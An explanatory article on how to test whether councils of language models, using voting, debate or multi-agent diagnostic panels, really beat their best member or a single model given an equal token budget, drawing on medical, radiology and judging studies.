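A fair test compares a council with its best member, gives a single model the same budget, and uses separate questions to choose the council's members. Leaving out any of these conditions usually makes the council look better than it is.

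A council can easily beat its average member without beating its best one. If three models are right 90%, 70% and 65% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 85% of the time. That is 10 points better than the average member but 5 points worse than the best.

A council may also do well simply because it collects more than one answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) illustrates this in *PACE* with experiments by Choi and colleagues, in which a debate among five copies of a small model beat a single copy by an average of 4.5 points. A vote on the copies' first answers beat the debate by about 3 points, and it always takes less computation because the debate starts with those same answers.

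Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons from these studies, a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model, and results were also reported for sampling one model repeatedly. Compared with repeated sampling, 53 of the 123 gains disappeared or became losses. The multi-agent system still did better in the other 70, although the repeated samples may have used fewer tokens.

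The council and the single model don't have to use exactly the same number of tokens. A council fails the test if it loses to a single model that used fewer tokens, and passes only if it beats one that used at least as many as it did.

Counting calls is not enough, because members that discuss also have to read one another's answers. For *K* members and *T* rounds, including the first answers, a debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers from one model:

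*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call, and each member reads only the others' latest answers. If five members answer once and revise twice, they make 15 calls. With answers as long as the question, *r* is one half, and the debate uses as many tokens as 35 separate answers. (Tokens are not the only cost. Companies often charge less for tokens a model reads than for those it writes, and members working in parallel may finish sooner than one model that thinks at length.)

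Choosing a council's members by their results on the test questions can make a lucky council look better than it is. Suppose ten councils each have a true accuracy of 80%. On a test of 200 questions, chance typically moves each score by almost 3 points, so the best of the ten would score about 84% if their scores were independent. The effect is smaller when councils share members, because their scores are more similar.

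Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 medical questions in *From Small to Large*. They tried every possible committee and reported the best one of each size as an upper limit on what choosing members could achieve. The best committee of four scored 1.1 points higher than the best single model, at 3.1 times the price. A vote of all 12 models, which involves no choosing, scored 88.0% and cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model, which scored 88.3%.

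### Five copies of GPT-4 on a medical exam

*Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more favourable results. A council of five copies of GPT-4 answered 325 sample questions from the US medical licensing examination. If all five gave the same answer, that was the council's answer. If not, a facilitator program, which also used GPT-4, summarised their reasoning, asked a question about the disagreement and put the exam question to them again, repeating the process until they agreed.

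After discussion, the final answers were right on 308 questions (94.8%), while a majority vote on the first answers was right on 298 (91.7%). Another table in the paper implies that the vote got 300 right, so the gain was eight to ten questions. Discussion corrected ten of 19 wrong majorities and made two of 46 right ones wrong.

This result passes some of the checks. All the members were the same model, so an average score couldn't hide a stronger member, and nobody picked the members from the test results. The vote on first answers is also a real baseline, equivalent to self-consistency with five samples. Discussion beat that vote here, unlike in Choi and colleagues' experiments with small models. This may be because GPT-4 is better at judging arguments, or because the copies discussed only when they disagreed.

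Shaikh and colleagues did not compare the council with a single model using equal compute. Disputed questions took an average of 2.4 to 4.1 rounds, depending on the stage of the exam, and the researchers did not try using those tokens for more samples and a larger vote instead. They took their single-model scores, 81% to 90% depending on the stage, from earlier studies. They also prompted each copy in the council to question its assumptions and reason step by step, so part of the council's lead over those scores may come from the prompt. A question typically took three to seven minutes, and some took 15.

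Newer single models have since reached similar scores. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 94.7% accuracy for both Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna on MedQA-USMLE, a larger set of questions from the same exam. The two sets differ, and the newer models may have seen some of the questions in training. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its answer options alone. But their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the score.

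### One model playing five doctors

Doctors have to decide which facts to look for, whereas a licensing exam supplies them all at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on this skill with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient. The system then asks questions and orders tests, and another model reveals only the findings the system requests. A third model judges the final diagnosis.

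Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper tests, and one checks the panel's work. The panel is therefore partly a council and partly a division of labour. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
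| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The clearest gain is financial, since with no budget limit the panel spent 40% less on visits and tests than o3 alone. Its 3.3-point lead in accuracy was not statistically significant. Combining several panels did raise accuracy significantly, at slightly lower cost than o3 alone.

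In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and spent $3,431 reaching the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

Equal token budgets matter little here because running the models cost about 15 cents per case. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases until they had settled the design, and the panel still had an advantage on them.

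The weak point is the prompt for o3 alone, which instructed the model to order tests and ask questions until it could make a diagnosis but didn't mention cost. The panel's roles included keeping a list of hypotheses, looking for contrary evidence and avoiding expensive tests. The comparison can't rule out that a single o3 model given the same advice would have saved just as much money. Likewise, several combined panels should be compared with several combined runs of o3. Across models from different companies, the panel system raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with larger gains for weaker models. That would make sense if much of the benefit came from the advice, which weaker models may need more.

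### Councils that failed to beat their best member

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four panels of three models each on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each panel voted under three conditions: with no extra material, with a clinician's explanation plus one distracting sentence, and with passages a program retrieved from a radiology website. This gave 12 comparisons between a panel and its best member.

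On average, the panels were less accurate than their best members. They also made more high-risk errors, which are wrong answers that could plausibly harm a patient, and showed more dangerous overconfidence, meaning risky wrong answers given with high measured confidence. They did equally well on a narrower category of unsafe answers.

Wind and colleagues reversed the signs of the safety measures so that a positive number always means the panel did better. The negative change they report in high-risk error therefore means the panel made more high-risk errors, not fewer.

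The best members were identified from the same 200 questions, where chance can easily move a score by 2 or 3 points. This favours the members, so the results are better evidence that voting didn't help than that it did harm. The choice of baseline matters more. With no extra material, the panels scored 6.5 to 13 points higher than the average of all 34 models in the study, so that comparison alone would have made them look successful.

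Asking one model repeatedly didn't help much either. For eight models without extra material, taking the most frequent of up to 20 answers raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0%. Each model gave nearly the same answer every time, so a vote had little random error to remove. Better information helped more. A clinician's explanation that left out the distracting sentence raised the average accuracy of the 34 models from 73.5% to 94.1%, but the clinician knew the correct answer. Retrieved passages, which a real user could obtain, raised it only to 76.0%.

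*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) used small models to judge whether a student model's answers were correct. It tested all ten possible panels of three drawn from the five best of 16 judges, using 64,824 judgements. The panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, while the best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55%.

The best panel's lead of 0.06 points, or about 39 judgements, is smaller than the standard error of 0.12 points. It is also the best of ten results. Laddha and colleagues say that a panel needs three times as many model calls, but the difference in tokens may be far larger. In the best panel, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B each give a verdict within ten tokens, while Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus may write up to 8,192. All ten panels came from the most accurate judges, which probably share many mistakes, so a more varied panel might have gained more.

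### Tests that match the budget

Direct tests at equal cost have produced conflicting results. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares councils with self-consistency on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. With comparable compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and a mixture of agents, in which models rewrite one another's answers, scored 2.7 points higher. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the same two methods on the same benchmark with an open-weight model. Neither beat self-consistency at equal token use, and debate scored 1.5 points lower.

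Gaps this small could reverse with different models, prompts or ways of counting cost. A mixed council also has an advantage if one of its members is stronger than the model used for repeated sampling. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) checks for this by running the same procedure with only copies of the council's best member, and reports that the mixed council did better.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) limits how many tokens a system may spend on thinking. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The multi-agent system is sequential, which makes it closer to a division of labour than to a council.

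| Thinking tokens requested | One agent | Several agents in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 33.3% | 46.2% |
| 500 | 48.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| 2,000 | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| 5,000 | 54.5% | 52.4% |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 51.6% |

The multiple agents have a large lead only at the smallest budget, and that comparison may be unfair. The budget limits thinking but not visible text, and at the smallest budget they wrote 527 visible words against the single agent's 138. They still wrote about twice as many as the single agent at the larger budgets, but the single agent was ahead there. The reported token counts are unreliable, according to the paper, so the comparison matches the budgets requested rather than the tokens used.

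There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion, since Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all members receive the same material, their messages can't add information about the right answer. Discussion can still help by giving the models more computation, but so can more samples or longer thinking. If the members have different documents, discussion can add information, provided they share and use it. In a test where each member had part of the evidence, debate beat a set of repeated samples that used less computation. However, debate did worse than both a placebo debate with mismatched messages and guessing among the four options.

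### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Agreement among a council's members might show which answers to trust, even if the council is no more accurate than its best member. Suppose three members each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.8%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 98.5% of the time.

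If all three models fail together on 10% of questions and err independently on the rest, each must get 88.9% of the remaining questions right to average 80% overall.

| Measure | Independent errors | Shared failure on 10% of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with a unanimous answer | 52.0% | 73.3% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| Two-to-one majorities that are right | 80.0% | 88.9% |

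Shared failures make the members agree more often, but they also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In this example, a two-to-one vote is even slightly more reliable than a unanimous one, because a split rules out the questions on which all three fail together. Real failures seldom overlap this completely, but the example shows why users should measure how reliable agreement is before relying on it.

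On the medical exam, the five copies of GPT-4 agreed immediately on 261 questions and were right on 254 of them, or 97.3%. When they disagreed at first, the initial majority answer was right only about 71% of the time.

Agreement was a much weaker sign of a correct answer in radiology. All three members of a panel chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions without extra material and 6.5% with retrieved passages. The worst case was a panel of large models (Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1) with retrieved passages. Its vote was wrong on 13% of questions, and all three models chose the same wrong option on 9% of questions. In more than two-thirds of its errors, then, there was no disagreement to warn a doctor.

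Agreement among one model's own samples can be just as misleading. Wind and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 100% means every sample gives the same answer. Without extra material, average agreement was 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between first answers. The medical-exam council always discussed until it was unanimous, and its final answers on the questions it discussed were right about 83% of the time. An organiser who wants to use disagreement as a warning therefore has to record the votes before discussion starts.

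### What to do when the members disagree

A council can abstain when its members disagree and pass the question to a person. Shaikh and colleagues suggest this for disagreements that persist but did not test it. Their figures suggest, roughly, that a doctor who took over whenever the first answers differed would have reviewed 64 of the 325 questions. Seven of the council's 17 errors came from unanimous first answers, which the doctor would not have seen. Even a doctor who was always right could have prevented only the other ten, or about one error for every six questions reviewed.

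A council can also reserve extra computing for disputed questions. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a panel of three specialist roles for predicting diagnoses from clinical notes. The program counts the specialists' votes when they agree and calls an arbitrator only for contested diagnoses. The researchers scored each method by F1, which falls when a method misses diagnoses or adds false ones.

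With Llama-3.1-70B, the panel scored 87.50 using about 15,500 tokens per note, while a plain majority vote scored 85.84 using about 6,300. The panel therefore used more than twice as many tokens to score 1.7 points higher. Self-consistency used around 19,000 tokens, ten times as many as a single answer, but scored barely higher than one. The panel's specialist roles may have supplied variety that repeated sampling from one prompt did not.

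*RE-PRESENT* (2026) presents the same question in altered forms to gather evidence for choosing between competing answers. It reports a better balance of accuracy and cost than self-consistency or debate. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proposes a statistical test for repeated sampling that decides how many samples each question needs, so easy questions use fewer calls.

### When the extra calls are worth paying for

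Whether a small gain justifies the expense depends on the cost of an error. If a council prevents one error per 100 questions and costs 10 cents more per question, it pays for itself only if an error costs more than $10. The best panel in *SLMJURY* prevented about one error per 1,670 judgements, using two extra model calls for each judgement. MAI-DxO's model calls cost only cents, but they influenced decisions about medical tests costing thousands of dollars.

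A council can also be worthwhile when nobody knows which model is best for a new kind of question. Wu and colleagues' council roughly tied with its best member on research questions while producing nearly three times as many tokens. The extra tokens may be a reasonable trade for not having to identify that member in advance. This reason largely disappears when there are enough labelled questions to find the best model. On Colombian law, for example, the best model beat the majority by about six points.

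If the best model is already known, a council can beat it at equal cost only if the other members contribute something that more samples from the best model would not. For example, they might make different errors, read different documents or suggest different questions to ask a patient. A user can test this by running the council and the best model on the same labelled questions with equal budgets.

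Whether discussion helps has to be checked separately. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's mathematical model, each round of discussion corrects a fixed share *c* of the members' wrong answers and makes a fixed share *s* of their right answers wrong. Discussion then raises the members' average accuracy only if it starts below *c*/(*c* + *s*). If a round corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong, the limit is 75%, so members that are already right 80% of the time would use extra tokens to become less accurate.
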